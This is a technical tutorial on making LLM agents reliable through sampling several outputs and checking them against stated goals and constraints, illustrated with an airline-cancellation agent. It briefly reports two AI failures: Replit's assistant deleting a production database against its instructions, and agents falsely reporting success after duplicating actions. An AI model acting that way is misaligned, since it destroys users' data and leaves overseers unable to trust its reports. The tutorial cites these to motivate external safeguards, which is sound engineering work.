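# Independent sampling and constraint checking for reliable LLM agents

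## Why long agent tasks fail, and the method in outline

Independent sampling and constraint checking are two techniques for making AI agents more reliable. With independent sampling, an agent's operators draw several outputs from its language model for the same decision, so one bad output doesn't necessarily determine the decision. With constraint checking, they specify the conditions an output must meet, and a program rejects outputs that don't meet them. Checking is more useful when combined with sampling because there are other outputs to fall back on when one is rejected.

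### Agents, samples and trajectories

A large language model (LLM) takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An agent is an LLM running in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a database query, reads the result and repeats until the task ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the conventional software that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and tracks state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and tool results on one task.

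Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can give different outputs. A setting known as the temperature, T, controls how different. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the software picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. It chooses the first 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Even then, two runs may differ because floating-point arithmetic on real hardware does not always repeat exactly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list this as a source of variation, along with sensitivity to wording. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, argue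 that agents need other testing methods because ordinary software testing assumes that a program behaves the same way each time.

A sample is one output drawn from the model for a given task or decision, either a single proposed action or a whole trajectory.

### An airline agent and an ambiguous request

Suppose a customer writes "cancel my Tuesday flight and keep the Friday one" to an airline's customer-service agent. The tools and rules in this example come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and works on a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can look up a booking (`get_reservation_details`), cancel one (`cancel_reservation`) or change its flights (`update_reservation_flights`).

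A written policy limits what the agent may do. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers may cancel business tickets, but they may cancel economy and basic economy tickets only if they bought travel insurance and have a reason it covers (health or weather). Before changing the database, the agent must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. The cancellation tool does not enforce the fare rules, so a call that breaks them still goes through.

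The request is harder than it looks because `cancel_reservation` cancels a whole booking. The customer doesn't say whether the two flights are in separate bookings, so the agent has to check. If they are, one call on the right booking does what the customer wants, provided the fare rules allow it. If they are the two halves of a round trip, the same call also cancels the Friday flight. The agent can't modify the booking instead, because the policy forbids changing the trip type and basic economy flights can't be changed at all. In that case, it should explain the problem to the customer or pass the request to a human colleague.

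### How small error rates compound

Many agent tasks take far more steps than this one. If N steps must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. According to Wang and colleagues, the chance drops below 50% at 69 steps. It drops faster when the success rate per step is lower. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must make four repairs, each with an 80% chance of success, and completes all four only 41% of the time. A poor score on a long task may therefore be due only to ordinary error rates compounding across steps.

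The formula is a baseline, and real agents do better or worse than it predicts, partly because steps differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about tokens. In the studies it cites, only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, so the risk is concentrated in a few decisions. The paper synthesizes other people's results and doesn't measure the error rates of the two kinds of token together on any benchmark, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 70% of the time, the whole task succeeds 63% of the time. If the hard step never failed, that would rise to 91%. For the airline agent, the lookup is an easy step, so extra samples and checks would be more useful at the decision to cancel.

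*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with measurements of 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks, each a small job done through a web service. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when they were tested individually, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Across all the models, excluding two families of chains with many tasks that no model could pass, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain's grade depends only on the final result and the earlier steps that later ones need, so mistakes in other steps don't lower it. The paper's other explanation is that a model that handles the start of a particular environment well tends to handle the rest well too. The paper did not separate the two effects, so the 33-point gap overstates the formula's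 error about competence.

Errors that later steps inherit, however, make long tasks more likely to fail. *Benchmarking the Residual* cites a study of 100 chains of software bugs in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong identifier or a missing filter stays in the agent's working material, and later steps reuse it as if it were right. For example, an airline agent that notes down the wrong booking number at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still cancel the wrong trip.

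An agent's ability to recover from errors matters as much as how often it makes them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model, using invented probabilities, in which a run is clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of permanent failure and a chance r of returning to clean. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps when r = 0, and about 60% do when r = 25%. The paper also includes annotations of 95 real failures in six multi-agent systems. The first fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that the information a check would need is often already available. However, an LLM did the annotating, and the sample contains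 no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch their own errors.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures of repeated attempts look alike and mean nearly opposite things. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability θ, then

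pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k  and  pass^k = θ^k.

With θ = 0.8 and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Because θ is unknown in practice, Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it by running each task n times and counting the c successes. For each task, they compute (c choose k) / (n choose k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, and then average over tasks.

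Two agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^5 scores when averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 33%. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth also has an 80% success rate, but its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails at random.

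For writing code, pass@k is often the right measure because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and a programmer can generate ten versions, run the tests and keep one that passes. The airline's customer gets one run, and a failed attempt may leave a cancelled flight behind. The airline needs to know whether the agent will handle this request correctly every time somebody makes it, which is what pass^k measures. Models that look similar on pass@k can differ widely on pass^k. Across the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, pass@5 ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

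An older result shows the pattern on airline tasks. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), GPT-4o succeeded on 42.4% of single attempts and had a pass^5 of 20.0%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been 0.424^5, or 1.4%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and failed others almost every time. Some of the airline tasks also had wrong reference answers. Without them, the single-attempt success rate was 55.3% and pass^5 was 29.4%. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that newer versions of the airline tasks include corrections.

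When a method draws many samples and chooses among them, the raw model's pass@k is an upper bound on the method's success rate, because it can't choose a correct sample if none was drawn. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses pass@k this way. The goal is to raise the pass^k of the finished system, where one attempt is one full round of sampling, checking and choosing.

### The method in outline

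For the airline request the steps run as follows.

1. State the goal in a form that a program or a person can check: when the agent finishes, the customer has no seat on Tuesday and still has one on Friday.
2. Declare the constraints, i.e., the conditions that an output, an action or a trajectory must satisfy. The fare allows cancellation, the customer has said yes, and the booking to be cancelled does not contain the Friday flight.
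3. Draw several samples of the next action before carrying out any of them.
4. Reject the samples that violate a constraint. The part that decides this is the checker (many papers say "verifier"), which may be a program, a proof tool, a test suite or another model.
5. Choose among the samples that are left, for instance by a vote.
6. Carry out the chosen action, or abstain, which means stopping without acting and handing the decision to a person or a fallback.

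Suppose the two flights share a booking and the agent draws five samples. Three would cancel the booking, one would remove the Tuesday leg, and one would tell the customer about the problem. A simple vote would cancel both flights. The checker rejects the three cancellations because the booking contains the Friday flight. It also rejects removing the Tuesday leg because that would change the trip type, which leaves only the message to the customer.

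The checker has to be outside the model it checks, because the model may not follow instructions in its prompt. Rabanser and colleagues cite the example of the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

Drawing several samples has a precedent in N-version programming, which Algirdas Avižienis described in 1985. Separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system compares their results. The precedent for rejecting bad samples is the acceptance test, which Brian Randell made part of a scheme for fault-tolerant software in 1975. If a program's result fails the test, an alternate version takes over.

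### Deciding before acting

When three samples each propose a cancellation, the harness must not execute all three. A sampled action is only text that gives a tool's name and arguments, and the airline's database does not change until the harness executes the call. If the harness executed each sample as it arrived, it would send every cancellation, including any for the wrong booking, and a later vote could not restore the seats.

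The separation is easy for a single decision. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes the usual pattern of sampling N candidate actions at each step and then picking one to execute. The separation is harder for whole trajectories, because the agent needs the result of one action to choose the next. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, describe how trajectories that share one live system can interfere with each other, as when one deletes a record and the others find it missing. Lookups change nothing, so all the samples can make them in parallel. For actions that do change something, each trajectory could have its own copy of the environment, although *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) warns that runs on separate virtual machines can still collide through a shared email account or shopping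 cart. Li and colleagues instead have a second agent predict how the system would respond, using only read-only queries to the real system. The airline agent can use a simpler method. It can look up the bookings once, show the results to every sample, and sample only the decision on what to do next.

Executing the chosen action exactly once also takes care, because when a request times out, the agent cannot tell whether the request or only the reply was lost. In *UndoBench* (2026), retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials on workflows where nothing blocked repeats. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services with deliberate faults. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the frontier models duplicated the action in just 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing,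 and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Agents also reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicated action, so their own reports are poor evidence that an action ran only once. All these rates apply to cases where a fault occurred and do not show how often such faults occur in service.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the service acts on each label at most once. Offering keys on every action cut duplicates in Li's tests from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. Changed keys are a particular problem for sampling because, as Wang and colleagues note, a model rewrites its request on each retry, and a key derived from the original wording may no longer match. It is safer for the harness to issue one key per decision, after the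 choice among samples, and reuse it until the airline's system replies.

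## Turning the request into a stated goal

For the airline request, the first step of the method is to state that the customer should have no seat on Tuesday and still have one on Friday when the agent finishes. But the request leaves open whether the agent may give up the Friday seat and buy it back a minute later, and what it should do if it can't cancel one flight without the other. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*.

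His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Another returns 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears more than once. Both fit the request. An LLM typically writes the first, so a user who wanted the second gets code that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer. A checkable condition would prevent this: the result must contain exactly the numbers that appear once in the input.

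Lahiri calls the translation of an informal request into checkable conditions *intent formalization*. He distinguishes it from *autoformalization*, which translates a complete text into logic. The airline's lawyers presumably meant its written policy to be complete, so a translator only has to preserve its meaning. But the customer wrote only one sentence, so whoever states the goal has to add what the customer left out, and may add it wrongly.

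### Forms of a stated goal

Lahiri describes four forms of specification for code. A test gives one input and the expected output. A code contract is a condition that the computer checks while the program runs, such as a postcondition, which must hold after an action. A logical contract covers every possible input, and a proof tool checks it without running the program. The most complete form, a domain-specific language, describes the desired behaviour in enough detail for software to generate the program from it. The 3DGen system produced parsers for 20 network protocol formats this way. Proving that code is correct in every case requires a much richer specification than a test, which takes little effort but covers few cases.

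An agent's goal usually concerns one customer and one database, so the forms look slightly different.

| Form | For the airline request | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | For a made-up customer with separate Tuesday and Friday bookings, the agent cancels the first and leaves the second | Run the agent on a test database |
| Postcondition | No active booking contains the Tuesday flight, and one contains the Friday flight | Query the database after the agent acts |
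| Target state | The Tuesday booking is cancelled and refunded, and every other record is unchanged | Compare the whole database with the expected one |
| Logical formula | The customer holds the Friday seat at every step and has no Tuesday seat at the end | Evaluate the formula on the planned or actual sequence of steps |

These forms catch different errors. An agent that also cancelled the customer's June flight would satisfy the postcondition. The target state would catch that mistake, but it's harder to write because it has to include every permitted change, such as the refund. Of the four, only the logical formula covers the agent's intermediate steps. The harness can also evaluate the formula on a proposed plan before the agent acts. With a query, the harness can detect a mistaken cancellation only after the seat is gone.

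### Soundness and completeness

A stated goal can be wrong in two ways, and Lahiri defines a measure for each. Both use test cases that pair an input i with a correct output o. A specification S is *sound* on those cases if it accepts every pair (i, o). Its *completeness* is the share of altered outputs it rejects when each o is replaced with an altered output o′.

The goal "no active booking contains the Tuesday flight" accepts the right outcome, in which the agent cancels only the Tuesday flight, so it is sound on that case. The three wrong outcomes are cancelling both flights, cancelling neither, and cancelling only the Friday flight. The goal rejects the last two but accepts the first, so its completeness is 2/3. Adding "and one contains the Friday flight" raises it to 3/3. An incomplete goal makes a checker accept wrong outputs (false acceptances), and an unsound one makes it reject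 correct outputs (false rejections).

Incomplete goals are easy to miss. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Automated completeness tests found the gap. Across the full evaluation, the tests also found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

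LLMs can write useful but far from complete specifications. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by LLMs caught one bug in eight, including some that an older tool for inferring program conditions had missed. Measuring a specification's quality also requires examples of correct outcomes, which nobody has for a new request. According to Lahiri, only the user can tell whether a specification is correct.

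### Comparing several formalizations

Sampling can show what to ask the user about. If a request is ambiguous, an LLM that formalizes it several times may produce different goals, and the differences show which parts are ambiguous.

1. Look up the relevant facts and fix a vocabulary, so that every formalization uses the same basic statements, such as "the customer holds a seat on the Tuesday flight".
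2. Have the model formalize the request several times, each time in a separate context so that no attempt can copy another.
3. Repair or discard formalizations that are not well formed.
4. Test the rest for logical equivalence. For each pair, a program searches for a situation in which one goal holds and the other doesn't.
5. If it finds no such situation, accept the goal.
6. If it finds one, describe the situation to the user and ask whether it would be acceptable. Drop the formalizations that conflict with the answer and return to step 4. If none are left, ask the user to restate the goal.

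For the airline request, let t mean that the customer holds a seat on the Tuesday flight and f that the customer holds a seat on the Friday flight. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", two samples might give these readings:

Reading A: at the end, ¬t ∧ f.

Reading B: at the end, ¬t, and at every step, f.

A third sample might give "at the end, ¬(t ∨ ¬f)", where ∨ means "or". This looks different from reading A, but the two have the same truth value for all four combinations of t and f, so comparing the wording would show a disagreement where there is none. Comparing the wording could also miss a real disagreement, because a model might paraphrase both A and B as "cancel Tuesday and keep Friday".

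To compare A and B, the program looks for a sequence of steps that satisfies one and violates the other. No sequence satisfies B and violates A, because a customer who holds the Friday seat at every step also holds it at the end. In the other direction there is one:

(t, f) → (¬t, ¬f) → (¬t, f).

If the agent cancelled a round trip and then rebooked the Friday flight, the customer would lose both seats and then get the Friday seat back.

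The difference doesn't matter if the flights are in separate bookings, because cancelling the Tuesday one satisfies both readings and the agent doesn't need to ask about them. But suppose they form a round trip, the fare allows cancellation, and the agent can make new bookings. Then the agent can satisfy A only by cancelling the whole trip and rebooking the Friday flight, and it can't satisfy B at all. To distinguish the readings, it can ask, "Your two flights are in one booking, and I can't cancel just one of them. I could cancel the whole trip and book the Friday flight again at today's price. Should I do that, or leave both flights as they are?" If the customer prefers to rebook, reading A remains; otherwise B does, and the agent leaves the booking alone.

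The customer answers a question about consequences without seeing a formula. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, applies the same idea to code. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri also warns that sampling enough candidate programs takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code, though this matters less for a goal that fits on one line.

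### What the comparison adds

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, automated the comparison and put LLM judges in the user's place. Their system, NeuroSTAR, translates English requirements into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write one formula at temperature 0.1 and one at 0.9. The system converts each of the four formulas into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts it if it satisfies the formula. For candidate i with automaton D_i, it then computes two differences:

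U_i = D_i \ ⋃_{j≠i} D_j  and  V_i = (⋃_{j≠i} D_j) \ D_i.

U_i contains the sequences that only candidate i accepts. V_i contains those that candidate i rejects and at least one other candidate accepts. If both are empty for every candidate, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the system picks up to five sequences from each set, and the judges decide whether the English text allows them. The generators receive the verdicts and revise their formulas. The design relies on the assumption that an LLM can judge one sequence more easily than it can write a correct formula.

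NeuroSTAR beat an earlier method, AdaRule, by 8 and 18 percentage points on two datasets from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous instructions. Plain prompting with the same models and examples is a better baseline for measuring what the comparison adds, and NeuroSTAR beat it by less, scoring 96.4% against 93.4% on one dataset and 100% against 97.4% on the other. With the ambiguous instructions left in, NeuroSTAR scored 75.8% on the second dataset, slightly below plain prompting at 76.5%.

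In the same work, the four generators wrote equivalent formulas for 86.7% of a set of robot instructions that averaged nine words, but for only 25.0% of sections of Virginia's driving code, which averaged 273 words. Asking about every disagreement would therefore be a small burden for requests like the airline customer's but a heavy one for long policies.

After rounds of feedback, the formulas converged for 107 of 108 sections of the driving code. This is weaker evidence than agreement among first drafts, because from the second round on, each generator sees all the other candidates. For each formula, human reviewers looked at one sequence it forbids and decided whether the law forbids it too. The law did in 89 of 106 cases (one of the 107 formulas was trivially true, so it forbids nothing). A formula that passes this test can still be wrong about other sequences.

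The most common problem was a poor vocabulary. Virginia's section on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and several other offences, but the vocabulary had one statement for all of them, so the generated formula amounts to "never drive aggressively". A poor vocabulary can also hide disagreements between samples. If the airline agent's vocabulary has no term for the price of a new ticket, two samples that differ on how much the customer would pay will look equivalent.

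Amazon uses a related method in a commercial product. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, use redundant formalization, which means translating the same text more than once and comparing the results. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, report that Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks implement the approach. An LLM translates a policy into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, and keeps a plain-language version beside each rule. A solver of this kind determines whether any assignment of values can make a formula true. To compare two formalizations φ and ψ, one gives it

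(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ).

If no case makes one of φ and ψ true and the other false, they are equivalent. If such a case exists, the solver returns an example, which an agent could turn into a question for the user.

Another way to get a second formalization is to have an LLM translate the first one back into ordinary language and formalize that, as Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett do in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A formal tool then tests whether the two formalizations are equivalent. If they aren't, the system traces the error to one of the translation steps and tries to repair it. They tested this on two Texas legal codes. The round trip can reveal meaning lost in translation, but it can miss a misreading in the first step. If the model reads the airline request as A when the customer meant B, translating A accurately into English and formalizing it again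 will produce A.

### Stated goals in working agents

Agents have sampled and checked their own goals since at least 2024. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) presents STARS, a method for a simulated robot that had to tidy a kitchen, store groceries and organize an office. For each object, STARS sampled many candidate goals from GPT-3, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed". The robot then checked whether it could parse each goal, see the objects mentioned and physically move them. When a check failed, it told the model what was wrong, for example that it could not see a cabinet, and sampled new candidates. GPT-4 chose among the goals that passed.

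The experiment separated the effects of sampling and checking. The columns show the percentage of goals achieved without help from a user.

| Condition | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompting method | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| More samples only | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| More samples, with checks and repair | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| The same, with GPT-4 choosing | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |

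Sampling more responses without filtering them did not improve performance, and made it worse on the office task. In the kitchen, more than 70% of the model's responses were goals the robot could not use, so extra samples helped only when the system could filter those out. The table reports one run per condition, but ten runs of the full method varied by only about two points.

When a user confirmed each STARS goal with a yes or no, completion reached 100% on all three tasks. The original method also reached 100% with a user's help, but the user had to write out many of the goals. On the kitchen task, STARS cut the user's input from 403 words to 127.

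*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) applies a stated goal to agents that use software tools. An LLM extracts the user's goal, any explicit constraints, and implicit safety requirements from the instruction, then writes them as one statement in Prolog, a logic programming language. A second model breaks the goal into tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Before each call, a Prolog program checks whether earlier steps have established its precondition and whether the input matches a known dangerous pattern. It then approves the call, asks for the user's confirmation, sends the call back for revision or rejects it.

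On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an LLM simulates the tools, RefineAct cut the share of tasks with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. The helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The verifier sent back 27% of proposed actions for revision, and in 68% of those cases the agent found an acceptable action within three tries. If all three tries failed, the agent could carry out its last proposal anyway. RefineAct increased the average time per task from 34 to 54 seconds.

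It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from stating the goal. The only baseline was an agent with no plan and no verifier, while RefineAct's plans came from a reasoning model, o1. The paper is also inconsistent about which model ran the agent, naming o1 in one place and GPT-4o-mini in others.

RefineAct formalizes each request only once and checks the result for valid syntax, which doesn't guarantee the right meaning. In the paper's own example, the user asks to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The stated goal includes the threshold, but in the plan the transfer's only precondition is that the balance is *known*. An account holding $800 would meet that precondition, and only the user's confirmation could then prevent a transfer that the user had ruled out. A second formalization that kept the condition would have exposed the difference. Batole and colleagues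 acknowledge that their verifier enforces the specification, which may differ from what the user wants.

### Deciding when to ask

An agent should ask for help often enough to be safe, but not so often that it becomes tiresome. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which an LLM proposes several possible actions and scores how likely each is to be correct. The robot keeps the actions that score above a threshold, which is set from data. If exactly one action is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

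The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns scores into sets with a guaranteed error rate. It needs N example requests whose correct actions are known. For each example, let s_i be 1 minus the model's score for the correct action, so a large s_i means the correct action scored low. For an acceptable error rate ε, let q be the value in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the s_i are sorted from smallest to largest. For a new request, the agent keeps every action whose score is at least 1 − q.

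Suppose an airline has 99 examples and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then q is the 90th smallest value. If q = 0.7, the agent keeps actions that score at least 0.3. For the round trip, suppose cancelling and rebooking scores 0.45, leaving both flights alone scores 0.35, and cancelling both scores 0.10. The agent keeps the first two actions, so it asks the user which one to take.

The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the examples, its value of s is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. That value therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest, in which case the agent keeps the correct action. The same argument works for any score computed the same way each time, so an airline could use the share of sampled formalizations that lead to each action.

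The guarantee has several conditions:

- New requests must resemble the examples. Strictly, they must be *exchangeable*, meaning that the order in which examples and new requests arrive carries no information. A change of fare policy or a holiday rush could break this. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, make the related point that a reliability estimate holds only for the model and the kinds of input that produced it, so a model update also calls for new measurements.
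- The correct action must be among those the model proposes, because no threshold can keep an action that isn't on the list.
- The labels on the examples must be right, and the user must choose correctly when asked.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee is an average over requests. If 5% of requests involve round trips and the agent confidently mishandles every one, it can still meet a 10% error limit. The airline would have to calibrate round trips separately to get a guarantee for them.

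Unlike KnowNo, testing formalizations for equivalence needs no labelled examples. It also produces the specific question to ask, but it gives no error rate.

### Agreement on the wrong reading

Agreement among several formalizations shows that the model reads the request consistently, but its reading may still differ from what the customer meant. Suppose 80% of customers who send this request would accept a rebooked Friday seat, and the model always assumes that they would. Its samples will all agree, however many are drawn, but the stated goal will be wrong for one customer in five.

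Saha and colleagues' results include such a case. On their synthetic dataset, NeuroSTAR matched the reference formula for 75.8% of instructions, and for all of them once the ambiguous ones were removed, so its errors were on instructions with more than one defensible reading. For example, "first go to A, then to B" may or may not forbid visiting B earlier as well. The dataset's labels consistently used the looser reading, but nothing in the instructions indicated this. Saha and colleagues accept a formula whenever all the generators agree on it, because in their tests the generators were much more likely to all be right than all be wrong. This is reasonable for instructions with one clear meaning, but it gives little protection when a whole class of requests is ambiguous in the same way.

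Using different models helps only to the extent that they misread different requests. Samani and Atkeson warn that LLMs can make similar errors when they share training data or context, so reliability estimates based on their agreement are too high.

Some of the information an agent needs is not in the request. In Kirk and colleagues' kitchen, every goal the robot used was reasonable, but only 77.5% were what the user wanted. One reason was that the robot couldn't tell clean dishes from dirty ones, and the user expected it to treat dishes on the table as dirty. When the researchers added that expectation and two similar facts to the prompt, completion rose to 92.5%.

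The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change, which is a useful safeguard. If the agent lists the loss of the current Friday seat and the price of the new one, a customer who meant reading B can refuse, even if every sample chose reading A.

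## Writing the preconditions and other constraints

A stated goal describes the outcome one customer wants, but not which bookings the agent may change to achieve it, whose permission it needs, or what it must look up first. An airline puts those requirements into constraints, which usually apply to every request.

### Kinds of constraint

| Kind | Example for the airline agent | What it can't express |
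|---|---|---|
| Output format | The output names an existing tool and fills in every required field | Whether the call makes sense |
| Argument type and range | The cabin is business, economy or basic economy | Whether the value is right for this customer |
| Precondition | Before a cancellation, the fare allows it and the customer has said yes | What the action will actually do |
| Postcondition | After a cancellation, the booking is inactive and the refund matches the fare | How the agent got there |
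| Invariant | At every step, the customer holds a seat on the Friday flight | Progress, since an agent that does nothing also satisfies it |
| Order over time | The agent looks up a booking before cancelling it | Whether the agent used what it found |

A program can check format, types and fixed ranges by reading the output alone. These checks take little compute, but they can't catch a well-formed booking number that belongs to another customer. A precondition that the booking's owner must match the logged-in customer would catch this error.

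Preconditions, postconditions and invariants depend on the state of the airline's system, while ordering constraints depend on what has already happened in the trajectory. A postcondition describes the state after an action, so the harness can use postconditions to filter proposed actions only if it can predict what each action will do.

### Where the data comes from

Evaluating a constraint takes a proposition that is either true or false, the data that decides it, and a trustworthy source for that data. The airline's fare rule makes a good example:

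may_cancel = (h ≤ 24) ∨ a ∨ b ∨ (i ∧ r).

Here h is the number of hours since booking, a means that the airline has cancelled the flight, b that the ticket is business class, i that the customer bought insurance, and r that the insurance covers the customer's reason. For an uninsured economy ticket booked three days ago on a flight that is still operating, every part is false, so the checker blocks the cancellation.

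Now suppose the agent misreads the ticket as business class. If the checker takes the fare from the agent's summary, b becomes true and the cancellation passes, so the mistake that led to the bad call also gets it approved. The checker should therefore take only the proposed action (the tool's name and the booking number) from the model and read h, a, b and i from the system of record, the database that the airline treats as authoritative.

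The customer's reason and consent are harder to check because they start out as conversation. *PROBE* (2026) has a flight-booking environment with 20 policies, and ordinary code can check 16 of them from tool arguments, tool results, replies and the database. The other four require judging meaning, including whether the customer explicitly confirmed. An airline could avoid that judgement by showing the cancellation details with a "yes" button and storing the answer with the booking number. The checker could then look up whether the customer agreed to that particular cancellation.

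Each condition needs a rule for missing data. If the database doesn't respond, a program may treat "this booking contains the Friday flight" as false and allow the cancellation. It is safer to phrase the condition positively, as "the record shows that this booking does not contain the Friday flight", and to refuse the cancellation when the program can't establish it.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested this kind of check on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A gate checked every call that would change the database against a set of rules and the current records, and returned refusals to the agent as ordinary tool errors. It refused 33 calls, 14 of them cancellations that the policy didn't allow. The success rate on single attempts rose by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26), and pass^2 rose from 26% to 44%. The share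 of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 percentage points. The baseline had no gate, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from reading the database rather than relying on the agent's account.

### Writing rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for rules that a harness enforces while an agent runs. A rule has a name and three parts:

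- `trigger` names the event that activates the rule: a change of state, an action the agent is about to take, or the end of the task. Developers can add events for their own domain, such as a call to a particular tool.
- `check` lists predicates, which are functions that return true or false. An exclamation mark negates one.
- `enforce` lists what to do. The options are `user_inspection` (ask a person), `llm_self_examine` (tell the model which rule it broke and let it plan again), `invoke_action` (carry out a set action) and `stop`.

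The following rule protects the Friday flight.

```
rule @keep_friday_flight
trigger
    cancel_reservation
check
    !booking_is_clear_of_kept_flights
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

When the agent proposes a cancellation, the predicate takes the booking number from the call and fetches that booking from the database. It returns true only if the lookup succeeds and the booking contains none of the flights the customer wants to keep. For a round trip it returns false, the exclamation mark turns that into true, and the rule blocks the call. The model then receives the reason and can propose a message to the customer instead. A failed lookup also blocks the call.

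The `check` part describes the forbidden case, which is easy to get backwards. If rule r has predicates p₁ to pₙ, then

r is violated ⇔ the trigger occurs ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ.

A rule applies only when all its predicates are true, so adding a predicate makes it apply less often. An airline that wants to block a cancellation if the fare forbids it *or* the booking contains the Friday flight should write two rules. A single rule with both predicates would block only the cancellations that meet both conditions.

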